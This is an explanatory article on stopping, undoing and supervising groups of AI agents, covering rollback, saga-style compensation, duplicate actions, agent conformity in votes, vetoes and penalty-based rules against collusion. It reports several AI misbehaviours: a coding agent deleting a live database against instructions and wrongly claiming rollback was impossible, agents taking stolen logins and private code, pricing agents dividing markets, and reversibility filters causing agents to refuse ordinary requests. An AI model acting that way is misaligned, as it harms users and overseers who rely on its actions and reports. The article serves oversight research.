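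This is a good argument against halting everything, but the bill also provides for narrower steps. Suppose 5,000 companies use a model and one company's agents are out of control. Suspending that company's account halts only its agents, while stopping the model halts the agents of all 5,000. Suspending the account is enough if the fault lies in how the company set up its agents. If the fault is in the model, other companies' agents may fail in the same way, so the case for stopping the model is stronger.

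Some of those businesses may provide essential services. If agents schedule ambulances or balance an electricity grid, a sudden halt could injure people even though the agents were doing nothing wrong. The bill would have the secretary consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. Moving a service to an earlier version of the model could keep it running, but that version may have the same fault.

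Alternatively, people can take over the agents' work. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise running essential functions without AI, so that they never become too dependent on a system to switch it off. This practice takes staff time even when nothing goes wrong, and an organisation that brought in agents to save on staff may no longer have enough people to do it.

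## What can be undone after agents have acted?

Stopping the agents does not undo what they have already done, including the retailer's 20 wrong refunds. How much an operator can correct depends on the kind of action.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three classes. Undoing a reversible action leaves no trace. For example, an agent that has ticked the wrong box in a form can untick it before submitting the form. A compensable action has a lasting effect that a second action can offset. If an agent announces a meeting that isn't taking place, it can send a cancellation, although people have already read the announcement. An irreversible action can't be undone or offset. The paper's examples are deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement.

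How reversible an action is often depends on the circumstances. A traveller may be able to cancel a hotel room for free until Friday, for a fee until Sunday and not at all after that. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores high, though sometimes only while a stated condition holds. A fee or other loss lowers the score, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, so a sequence with nine reversible steps and one irreversible step scores 0.

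POLAR scores how reversible a change is before an agent makes it, and blocks any change that scores below 0.80. In simulated airline customer service, this raised the average task score of four out of six models by 0.11 to 0.18 points. But across airline, retail and telecom tasks, scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. One of the larger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in retail, perhaps because an agent limited to reversible actions has to refuse many ordinary requests. Kang and colleagues caution that the task score does not directly measure how much harm the filter prevented.

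An agent's claim that an action can or cannot be undone is weak evidence. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data or spent days rebuilding it. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly treats a deletion as recoverable has less reason to avoid it.

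### What a checkpoint brings back

A checkpoint of a group of agents may contain their messages, plans, memories and shared files. According to *MatOS* (2026), a paper on agent software for materials research, the framework LangGraph uses checkpoints to recover from failures and to branch from an earlier state. *MatOS* also describes a tool that keeps a log of events, which programs can add to but not change, and recovers by replaying it. If language models produced some of those events, the replay has to reuse their recorded outputs, since the models might answer differently a second time.

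A rollback cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent. The restored agent may send a second one, because it has no record of the first.

A rollback also discards good work. Suppose 20 agents share a project folder, and the system saves the folder and the agents' memories every hour on the hour. A false figure enters the folder at 10:20, and someone notices it at 12:50. The checkpoints from 11:00 and 12:00 already contain the figure, so the operator has to restore the 10:00 checkpoint. Each agent loses 2 hours and 50 minutes of work, nearly 57 hours in total. If only three agents used the figure, most of that work was sound. The operator could keep it by removing only the results that depend on the figure, but would need to know which ones do.

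### The saga, an idea from databases

Databases prevent half-finished changes more strictly, by grouping several changes into a transaction so that either all of them take effect or none does. A transaction can also hide the intermediate state from other users, often by locking the records involved. Locking records for a fraction of a second is acceptable, but a task that takes hours would keep everyone else waiting, and separate companies seldom let one another lock their records.

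In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for such long tasks. As Chang and Geng explain in *SagaLLM* (2025), a saga splits a task into steps *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>n</sub>. Each step is a small transaction that takes effect at once, and each *T*<sub>i</sub> has a compensating step *C*<sub>i</sub>. If step *T*<sub>j</sub> fails, the system runs

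*C*<sub>j−1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>.

If the third of five bookings for a trip fails, the system compensates by cancelling the second booking and then the first. The failed step needs no compensation because a small transaction that fails changes nothing.

The saga avoids holding locks for a long time by giving up some of the protection of a single transaction. Other users can see and use the result of each step before the whole task has finished. If the task then fails, the system undoes results that they may already have relied on.

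### One mistaken order and four agents

Suppose a shop has 10 heaters available, and its software mistakes a customer's request for a quote for an order of eight. Three agents process the order, and a fourth reacts to the change in stock:

- At 10:00 the stock agent reserves eight heaters, which leaves two available.
- At 10:01 the payment agent charges the customer's saved card €400.
- At 10:02 a purchasing agent sees that only two heaters are available. Its rule is to buy 20 more whenever the figure falls below five, so it places an order with a supplier.
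- At 10:03 the messaging agent sends the customer a confirmation.

At 10:05 another customer buys one heater, which leaves one. At 10:10 the first customer complains, and the shop halts the agents.

The saga for the mistaken order has three steps, and the shop compensates for them in reverse. It withdraws the confirmation, refunds the €400, then releases the eight heaters. This sequence limits the damage if a step fails. If the shop released the heaters first and the refund then failed, the customer would have paid for heaters that the shop might already have sold to someone else. Because the shop withdraws the confirmation before it issues the refund, the withdrawal message should say that a refund will follow.

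To release the heaters, the stock agent adds eight to the current figure, raising it from one to nine. Restoring a checkpoint from just before 10:00 would instead set the figure to 10. That would erase the sale at 10:05, and the shop could sell a heater it no longer has.

The three compensations do not affect the supplier's order, because the purchasing agent was not part of the saga and had only read a number. If nobody cancels that order, the shop will end up with 29 heaters. Undoing the stock agent's work therefore requires undoing the purchasing agent's work too. The full sequence, from the latest action to the earliest, is the confirmation, the supplier's order, the charge and the reservation.

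The shop doesn't have to undo every decision based on the wrong figure. If the purchasing agent's rule had been to reorder below 12, it would have bought more heaters even with the correct figure of 10, so its order could stand. To judge this, the shop needs to know which figure the agent read and which rule it followed. A log that records only changes would show the purchase but not its connection to the mistaken sale.

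Some effects remain even after all four compensations. The customer was without €400 for a while, and the shop may have paid card fees. The supplier may charge for the cancellation or may already have shipped the heaters. Someone who wanted three heaters at 10:03 saw only two available and may have bought elsewhere.

### Three systems that undo agents' work

SagaLLM applies the saga to groups of language-model agents. It keeps a record, outside the models' context, of what each agent did and why, and of which operations depend on which. When a booking fails, the system follows the dependencies to find the other bookings it has to cancel. Separate validation agents check prices, dates and other constraints.

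Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems about a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner. In one, an accident near the airport at 1:00 p.m. tripled travel times. The language model DeepSeek R1, working alone, then scheduled a driver named Pat to leave for the airport, although Pat had arrived there at 12:40. Such a mistake is dangerous during recovery because a model that loses track of completed actions cannot work out what to undo. SagaLLM's log treats completed actions as fixed. The problems involved only schedules, so no airline or hotel had to accept a cancellation. Chang and Geng discuss individual schedules and give no success rates.

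Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. According to Kang and colleagues, STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each limited batch of repair actions and measures how severe the cloud system's problems are. An undo agent keeps a list of the actions and reverses them if severity rises. For example, if severity is the number of failing services and a repair raises it from two to five, the undo agent reverses the repair. This test is simpler than judging whether the repair was a good idea, but it misses damage that the severity score does not measure, such as deleted records.

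*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of ordinary software that sits between agents and their tools and logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't help, it uses a language model to find an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others. It then tells the agents what happened. For example, an agent that was about to charge a fee for changing a reservation can see that the change did not go through.

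| | SagaLLM | STRATUS | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the compensating action | A language model, while it builds the workflow | An undo agent, from the list of actions taken | The developer or the tool's maker, or a language model if neither has specified one |
| How the system checks the outcome | Validation agents look for broken constraints and dependencies | The severity score must be no worse than before | The compensating call must run without an error |
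| What the developers tested | Four planning problems | Two benchmarks of cloud faults | Customer service and planning tasks, some with unexpected failures |
| Main result | Better handling of disruptions than single models, without success rates | At least 1.5 times the repair success rate of earlier agents | Similar or better success than a rebuilt SagaLLM on most tasks |

The figure for STRATUS in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, compares whole systems, so it does not measure the effect of the undo agent separately from the rest of STRATUS. The review also covers agents that companies use in live cloud operations, but cautions that every report from live use came from the company that built the agent and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

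### Can a language model choose the right compensation?

Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the workflow's code, find each compensating action and fill in its inputs. The model may invent something at any of these steps. It might correctly choose to cancel a flight but enter the wrong reservation number and cancel another passenger's trip.

RAC lets people settle the choice in advance. The maker of a flight-booking tool can add a line to the tool's description that names "cancel_flight" as the compensation for "book_flight", and any agent that uses the tool through RAC gets that pairing. The line doesn't specify the inputs for the cancellation. A developer can separately specify that the cancellation takes the confirmation number from the booking, but if nobody does, RAC uses a language model to find the right number. Ordinary code works out the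 order of the compensations from the log.

Most of the tests did not use this safeguard. Unless they stated otherwise, Perera and colleagues had a language model identify both the compensating actions and their inputs. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of keeping a log and handling errors outside the agent than about the value of fixed pairs.

The test that most directly required undoing completed work asked an agent to make bookings for three people. The third booking was rigged to fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while ordinary LangGraph agents failed every time. RAC took less than half as long as SagaLLM but used about twice as many tokens. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs.

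Perera and colleagues report no result for this task with pairs specified by a person. With such pairs, RAC succeeded in all 21 runs on seven other tasks, but ordinary agents also solved five of those tasks every time. Having a person specify the pairs is a sensible answer to the objection, but these experiments barely test it.

The comparison with SagaLLM also needs some caution, because Perera and colleagues could not get the published code to run, received no reply from its developers, and rebuilt parts of it themselves. When they ran this version without its usual limits on a task in which machines broke down permanently, it got stuck making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. This only wastes time and computing power in a simulation, but with real bookings each needless cancellation could incur a fee or lose a seat.

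Another weakness of RAC is that when it finds no compensation for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues made this choice because raising an error would interfere with harmless actions that have no inverse, such as printing text. But RAC therefore also skips a bank transfer that has no registered compensation, even though the transfer may be the most serious action to undo. Tool makers could prevent this by labelling each tool as harmless, compensable or irreversible, so that the software alerts a person when it cannot undo something important.

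A compensating call can also run without an error and still fail to restore the earlier state, as when an airline cancels a flight but keeps the fare. Yang and colleagues therefore had a verifier compare fresh screenshots with the intended result. The verifier did not see the agent's reasoning, but it ran on the same language model, so the two could still make the same mistake. Their system returned to an earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two simpler agents on the same model never did so, in three and five such trials respectively, but they had no command for restoring anything.

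### When an action happens twice

Recovery becomes harder when an agent can't determine whether its last action worked. Suppose the payment agent charges €400 and the connection breaks before the payment company's confirmation arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a charge that never went through. If it tries again, the customer may pay €800.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) let a simulated service carry out a request and then suppressed the confirmation. Agents built on two small language models completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply retried the request duplicated the action in 53% of all trials.

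The standard remedy for duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when an agent repeats a request. A service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of acting again. In the experiment, keys raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. But only three of the 12 services recognised keys, so the overall share of trials with duplicates fell only from 53% to 45%.

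A log on the agent's side did not solve the problem, because it recorded what the agent had sent and not what the service had done. Agents that kept one did about as well as those that simply retried. RAC could have the same problem. It retries calls whose errors look temporary, so it might charge a customer twice if the payment service does not detect repeated requests.

Restarting from a checkpoint creates the same risk, since an agent restored to its state at 10:00 may repeat a charge it made at 10:01. A key helps only if the restarted agent produces the same one, so the software should derive it from something fixed, such as the order number. A key derived from the wording of the request will change if the language model phrases the request differently the second time. Before restarting, the operator can also ask the payment company which charges it has made.

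After a restart, an agent may also submit an action it was preparing when the operator changed the task. Yang and colleagues' system numbers each version of a task and discards any action that an agent proposed under an earlier number. This stops outdated actions before they are sent, but it cannot recall those already sent.

### Copies in other agents' memories

The false stock figure may still have effects after the mistaken order is reversed. The purchasing agent might have noted that heaters were selling quickly, and a planning agent might have used that note in its winter forecast. Correcting the stock figure does not correct the note or the forecast.

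The operator cannot always delete such a belief, because an agent may have mixed it with true information. Suppose the planning agent had recorded three genuine sales, of one, one and two heaters, as well as the false sale of eight. The false sale raises the average from about 1.3 heaters per sale to three. If the agent stored only the average, nobody can correct it without going back to the individual sales. A written summary has the same problem, and the error is harder to spot.

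*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep memories, permissions and commitments from one session to the next, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The 435 works it classifies focus more on storing and retrieving this information than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or giving it up. The survey covers published work rather than products in use, and does not claim to cover the whole field.

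Rolling back every agent's memory would remove the copies made since the checkpoint, but it could also bring back things the operator had removed on purpose. If the operator revoked an agent's permission at 11:00 and later restored the state from 10:00, the agent might have the permission again. The current list of permissions therefore has to stay outside the checkpoint, or the operator has to reapply every revocation made since the checkpoint before the agents resume.

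### Commitments to outside parties

An operator can order a compensation inside one company, but usually has to ask for one when other companies are involved. When the shop cancels its order for 20 heaters, the supplier's agent may already have booked a lorry and bought parts from a manufacturer. Each of those companies decides whether to accept a cancellation. If three companies in a chain must all agree, and each agrees 80% of the time independently of the others, the chain can be undone only about half the time.

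The shop also can't see how far its mistake has spread. Its log doesn't show what the supplier did next, and the supplier may not want to reveal whom it buys from. Each company can undo its own part and notify the next one, but nobody has a complete list of what still has to be undone.

Some effects cannot be compensated for. Hugging Face could replace the logins that OpenAI's agents had stolen, making the old ones useless, but it could not make its private code secret again once the agents had downloaded it. On the open internet, an agent may not even know whom to contact. A large group can sometimes agree to reverse changes to a shared record, as users of the Ethereum blockchain did in 2016, but a single shop cannot count on such an agreement.

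Companies can make such situations rarer by agreeing in advance how long a partner has to cancel and who pays for it. Chang and Geng's travel system stores cancellation policies and deadlines with each booking, because a compensation that arrives a day late may no longer work. If a hotel's free cancellation period ends at 6 p.m., the system has to detect any problem with the flight before then to cancel the room without a fee.

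Delaying the steps that are hardest to undo also helps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists deferring an action and rolling it back as separate interventions. Deferring often takes less work. Had the purchasing agent waited 15 minutes before ordering, the customer's complaint would have arrived first and the shop would have had nothing to cancel with the supplier. The wait would also delay every genuine order by 15 minutes, which hardly matters for heaters but could matter a great deal for a hospital running out of blood.

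## Can checks on group decisions catch a mistake before it is carried out?

Cancelling a plan is usually easier than undoing its effects, so decisions are worth checking before any agent acts on them. One common check is a vote. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly three are right in about 31% of cases, four in 36% and all five in 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 11 such agents, it is right about 92% of the time.

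### What a vote is worth when agents share errors

Now suppose that in 60% of cases all five agents copy one answer, for instance because they have read the same file. In those cases the vote is no better than a single agent, and overall accuracy is only

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 83.7% ≈ 75%.

Adding agents helps little. Even a group large enough to make no errors in the other 40% of cases would have an overall accuracy of 82%.

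Copying also makes unanimous agreement more common but less reliable. Five independent agents all agree in about 17% of cases, and when they do, they are right about 99% of the time. With copying, they all agree in about 67% of cases but are right in only 73% of those, which is hardly better than asking one agent.

A vote can even make a mistake more likely. If a misleading question leaves each of five independent agents with only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

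Real models are far from independent. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that erred independently would match only a third of the time. The 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it is not the copying rate in the example above. But it weakens a common argument for voting, which is that agents who are right will agree while those who are wrong will split their votes. If two of five agents are right, they win when the other three all give different wrong answers and lose when all three give the same one.

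### How agents give way to majorities and titles

Agents that start out independent can begin to conform once they talk, meaning that they move towards other agents' answers by more than the evidence justifies. An agent that believes a part works should change its mind if it learns that four others have tested the part and found it broken, but it has much less reason to if it learns only that they disagree.

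In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a group of agents investigated a popular but false news story. Seven agents searched quickly and trusted prominent sources, while three checked specialist sources. Another agent weighed the evidence over five rounds and judged whether the story was true. Its final verdict was wrong in six of ten runs. The experiment can't separate the effect of the majority's size from the effect of its sources' popularity, because the larger group always had the popular sources.

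In another experiment, a moderator tended to move towards the larger group's view, whether that view was right or wrong. It had to choose between two remedies for an overheating phone. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while engineers who had found a software bug wanted to patch it. The experiment was designed so that the patch was the right remedy. With seven analysts and three engineers, the moderator gave up its initial preference for the patch in all four runs. With three analysts and seven engineers, it gave up an initial preference for slowing the processor in three of four runs, which improved the decision.

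A title had an even stronger effect than numbers. Five agents worked in sequence on a patient's treatment plan. The second recommended the plan that clinical guidelines supported, and the third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a worse one. An auditing agent and a summarising agent came last. When the instructions didn't mention the clinician's standing, the final plan was right in all ten runs. When they called the clinician highly experienced, it was wrong in all ten, even though they also warned that authorities can be mistaken. Both the auditor and the summariser changed their choice. The experiment used only one form of the cue, so it doesn't show how often titles sway decisions in practice.

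### Why a larger group may decide differently

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the number of agents in a group affects what the group settles on. In their game, two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. After many rounds, the whole group usually uses the same word.

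The group's choice often differed from what single agents preferred. Single agents on four models had nearly the same initial tendencies for the pair "her" and "his", but groups on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The researchers simulated large groups using the models' measured word probabilities, after checking that such simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

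Neither word is correct, so the study concerns conventions, not mistakes. Still, it gives operators who have tested a voting rule on three agents a reason to retest it before using it with 30.

### Can a system keep the useful changes of mind and block the rest?

When an agent changes its answer to match its peers, it may correct a mistake or make one. An ideal filter would allow the corrections and block the new mistakes. In the July 2026 preprint *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu argues that any such filter can be no better than the agent's knowledge of its own accuracy. A change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so the filter has to judge the original answer to decide whether to block the change.

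In one run, a small Qwen model correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After receiving the opposite answer from three peers, it switched to theirs. A filter could have reliably blocked the switch only if it could determine which way heat flows.

Hu measured how well a model's stated confidence, word probabilities and internal activity indicate whether its first answer was right. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Across six families of models, the best signals scored between 64% and 89%. A filter that caught about 95% of the harmful changes of answer also blocked most of the useful ones. A classifier that read one model's written reasons for changing its answers did no better than chance.

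Hu also altered the internal activity associated with right answers to test whether models would then keep those answers in particular. Within the range suited to ordinary use, this changed how often models switched answers, but harmful and useful switches increased or decreased together.

A group's final answer depended heavily on its members' starting answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right ended with the right answer 71% to 100% of the time. Groups that started mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time, and increasing the group size from 6 to 24 agents made no difference.

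These results come mainly from small open models released in 2024 or earlier, on multiple-choice questions. In the tests of individual agents, the agents saw their peers' answers without the reasons behind them, which would have given them more information. Hu's definition also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as useful, although such a switch would not help a group. A signal that scores 89% still has some value, since an operator could use it to choose which changes a person should review.

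### When reopening a decision helps

A system can decide when the whole group should reconsider a question, instead of judging each agent's change of mind. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested several rules for making this decision, modelled on theories of human leadership, with teams of three agents. The agents first answered separately, and every rule started from the same recorded answers, so any later difference between the rules' results came from the discussion.

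One rule accepted answers that matched the majority's and had the other agents revise theirs. It almost always kept the first majority's answer. Another rule reopened the question when the agents disagreed, or when they agreed but gave different reasons.

The reopening rule produced a statistically significant gain in only one of 12 combinations of model and task, in which Llama 4 Scout judged everyday social behaviour. In 300 runs, the first majority was wrong 172 times. Reopening corrected 49 of those decisions but turned 23 of the 128 correct decisions into wrong ones. This raised accuracy from 42.7% to 51.3%, compared with 43.3% for ordinary discussion.

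In one repaired case, someone had dragged their partner to a film. One agent correctly called this unacceptable, and the other two called it acceptable. After the rule reopened the question, one of the two switched, which gave the right answer a majority. One spoiled case was about feeding a pet leftovers against a vet's advice. All three agents correctly answered "unacceptable", but their reasons contained enough hedging to trigger another round, and all three switched to saying that it depends. The right answer in these cases is the label in the dataset, and Kwak chose cases on which people partly disagreed, so some of the repairs are open to dispute.

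By the condition for useful intervention, reopening at these rates repairs more majorities than it spoils only if more than about 39% of first majorities are wrong, and here 57% were. Across all 12 combinations, the rule repaired 14% of wrong majorities and spoiled 4.1% of right ones, so the threshold was about 23%.

The timing of the extra round mattered. In another set of runs, the rule reached 51.7%, compared with 47.7% when Kwak reopened questions at random about equally often. Most of the benefit came from reopening two-to-one splits. Without that trigger, the rule repaired 7% of wrong majorities instead of 28%. With five agents instead of three, the rule still did better than ordinary discussion (49.3% versus 44.0%).

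Reopening decisions did not help every team with a high error rate. On the same social questions, a team running on a Gemma model reached a wrong first majority about as often as the Llama team, but reopening corrected only 4% of its wrong majorities and made 8% of its right ones wrong. On competition mathematics, ordinary discussion produced more accurate answers than the reopening rule with all three models Kwak tested. Discussion raised Llama's accuracy from about 60% to 74%, compared with 68% under the rule. Agents may find a wrong calculation by redoing it, but a wrong judgement about manners is harder to expose.

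Kwak also let another copy of the same model coordinate the team in its own words, without a rule. With Gemma, this lowered accuracy on every kind of task, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points compared with the first vote.

### Checks on how agents reach a decision

The most direct protection against conformity is a blind first vote, in which each agent commits to an answer before it sees any other. The platform must store these votes so that agents can't change them later. Kwak's results support counting them. Only two of 36 comparisons between a leadership rule and the first vote showed a significant gain for the rule, both with Llama on the social questions. But a blind vote does nothing about errors the agents bring with them. If they have all read the same false file, they will agree on it without any discussion.

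When agents speak in turn, the early speakers may sway the later ones. Varying the order prevents the same agent from having that advantage every time, but it does not remove the influence. For example, if five agents have accuracies of 90%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 60%, and the group always follows the first speaker, rotating who speaks first gives an average accuracy of 70%. The group would be right 90% of the time if the best agent always spoke first, and 60% of the time if one of the weakest did.

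Changing the order in which agents speak is more useful as a test. If the same agents reach a different decision in a different order, the evidence did not settle the question, and somebody should review it. The test will miss an error that all the agents share, because they will make it in any order. Huang and colleagues kept the order of their medical agents fixed, so their experiment does not show whether the biased clinician would have had less influence if it had spoken earlier.

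An assigned dissenter argues against whatever answer the group favours, so that no agent faces a unanimous group. Hu's tests of individual agents suggest this would help, because agents abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when facing a unanimous wrong panel as when facing a mixed one. But an agent that keeps its right answer can still be outvoted. In the small number of Hu's group discussions where a minority was right about a hard question, the majority outvoted it 71% to 100% of the time.

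Kwak tried a related rule that recorded minority objections and made the majority defend its answer. With Llama on the social questions, this reached 46.7%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary discussion and 51.7% for reopening. The rule applied only when agents already disagreed. An agent instructed to dissent, by contrast, will also object when the group is right, and if it objects every time, its objections don't help identify which decisions are wrong.

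Running the agents on different models only partly addresses errors that come from shared training, as Kim and colleagues' 60% figure shows. In Hu's experiments, mixed groups scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, while their best single members scored 71% to 77%. An operator who knew which model was best would have done better to use it alone. An operator who didn't know would need to compare the mixed group with an average member. Using different models also offers little protection when the agents share a false file, as in AI Village.

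### Checks between the decision and the action

A separate verifier can examine a decision before anyone carries it out. If it has its own access to the facts, for example by running the code or asking the bank for the account balance, it can add information that the group lacks, which more discussion cannot do. Hu recommends such a verifier for this reason. The recommendation is based on the limits of filtering and not on a trial of verifiers, but a claim-checking layer built by Xie and colleagues gives it some support. That layer kept most final products free of planted errors when it had a reliable record to check against. Such a record is easier to obtain for some kinds of work than for others. Reid and colleagues note that programs can check software and its errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner.

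The auditor in Huang and colleagues' medical experiment shows how a verifier can fail. Its instructions were to check for allergies, dangerous combinations and wrong doses, and the inferior plan could pass all these checks. It could also see whose plan it was. A verifier is more likely to remain independent if it receives the proposal and the evidence without the names, titles or number of votes behind the proposal. It also has to check whether the plan is the right one.

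A supermajority rule requires more votes than a simple majority, for example four out of five. It blocks narrow majorities, which are the most likely to be accidents. The table applies the rule to the five agents from the beginning of this section.

| How the agents err | Simple majority: wrong decisions | Four of five: wrong decisions | Four of five: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 16% | 3% | 44% |
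| All copy one answer in 60% of cases | 25% | 19% | 18% |

The rule removes most wrong decisions when errors are independent, but only about a fifth of them when agents often copy each other. It also leaves many questions undecided, so the operator has to choose what happens then. Kwak's results suggest discussing narrow splits again, at least where the first majority is often wrong. Failing that, the group should default to the safer option. Requiring four votes to send a payment will reduce the number of wrong payments, but requiring four votes to halt a runaway process will often let it continue. Groups of agents that vote on their own rules face the same choice of threshold.

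A veto lets one agent or person block an action regardless of the vote. This helps when only a minority has noticed the problem, like the three engineers in the phone experiment. Suppose each of five agents independently notices a bad plan 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a good plan 10% of the time. If any of them can veto, only 0.24% of bad plans pass, but only 59% of good plans do. If just one agent has a veto, 90% of good plans pass, but so do 30% of bad ones. If the agents share blind spots, more bad plans would get past the five vetoes than this calculation suggests. One faulty agent with a veto could also block everything.

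A veto also needs enforcement, which the vetoes among OpenAI's agents lacked. The software that carries out actions has to block any action under a veto.

Finally, the system can hold an approved action for a set time before carrying it out. This catches mistakes that come to light soon after the decision, as happened with the customer's complaint about the heaters. It fails if nobody uses the time to check the action. One of OpenAI's agents allowed 40 seconds for objections, which would be too short for a person to read the plan.

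Under oversight saturation, actions arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, so some take effect without review however long the delay is. The operator has to reserve the delay for costly or irreversible actions and make sure that new information can arrive during it, such as a test result or a reply from the person affected. More discussion among the same agents is a poor use of the time, since the moderator in the phone experiment moved towards the larger group even when that group was wrong. A decision to halt agents should take effect immediately, because the agents would keep working during any delay.

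## Can rules and penalties bring a group back, and can agents write them?

A vote, a veto or a delay can stop a single bad decision. These checks help less against two selling agents that avoid competing with each other, because each decision looks reasonable on its own and the harm comes from the pattern. Changing the pattern requires changing what the agents gain from it.

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose enforced rules because they doubt that training is enough. They think a capable model may learn a goal its developers didn't intend and treat its instructions as optional when they obstruct that goal, and that agents that behave well alone may drift into collusion together. They would leave the agents as they are and set penalties and rewards so that agents do best by obeying the rules. A companion experiment tested this approach on collusion, but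 not on agents with hidden goals.

### One firm's path through a governance graph

The proposal's main tool is a governance graph, which is a public, machine-readable set of states, permitted moves between them, and penalties. Software applies the graph to agents while they run. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built one in *Institutional AI* for a simulated market with two firms and two products. A separate agent runs each firm and decides every round how much of each product to make. The rules are mainly meant to prevent market division, where each firm takes over one product and leaves the other to its rival.

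A firm starts in the "Active" state. Each round, a program called the Oracle applies fixed formulas to the public record of quantities, prices and market shares. One formula squares the two firms' shares of a product and adds them. The result is 0.5 if they sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. If one firm makes 80 units and the other 5, it is about 0.89.

When such measures cross their thresholds, the Oracle opens a case with the evidence. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows a move from "Active" to "Warning", makes the move and records it in a log that accepts only additions. A warning costs the firm nothing. In one run, a notice in round 5 put both firms under review until round 11 and advised them to spread their production across both products.

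If the firm doesn't change course, the Controller starts to fine it. The first tier takes 35% of the round's profit, the second 75% and the third all of it, with a minimum of $200. In another run, a firm using GPT-5 Mini was paying the top rate by round 25 and had lost $3,028.20 in total. The last penalty is suspension, which forces the firm's output to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

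The firm can also return to good standing, since a firm already paying the maximum fine would otherwise have no reason to change. Two consecutive clean rounds earn it a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one tier. It gets no relief while the sum of squared shares is above 0.65. A recovering firm goes through a short rehabilitation period before it is "Active" again, and further breaches during that period put it back under review.

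### A written prohibition and an enforced rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives. In one, the firms had no governance and tried to maximise long-run profit. In the other, each agent's instructions included a fixed text that prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that someone might be monitoring its decisions. Agents that ignored this text faced no penalty. The agents could not send each other messages, but they saw the last 30 rounds of the market and kept notes from round to round.

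The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score compares how far the firms specialise and how concentrated each product's sales are with a competitive benchmark, in which each firm chooses its best output given the other's. Each figure in the table is the average score for a pair of firms over 15 runs.

| Models running the two firms | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced graph |
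|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast (both) | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini (both) | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (both) | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Collusion was severe in 45 of 90 runs without governance, 40 with the written prohibition and 5 with the graph. The prohibition helped the Grok pair, but the GPT-5 Mini pair had a higher score with it than without. The graph lowered the score in all six pairings.

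The threat of penalties alone was not enough. The Controller acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Collusion was still strong or severe in 24% of runs.

The comparison also favoured the graph in two ways. First, the researchers tried several sets of penalties and kept one that worked well, whereas the prohibition was a single fixed text. They did test the chosen penalties on fresh runs. Second, agents under the graph received a new notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover. Testing the notices without the fines would show how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

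### Does a lower collusion score help buyers?

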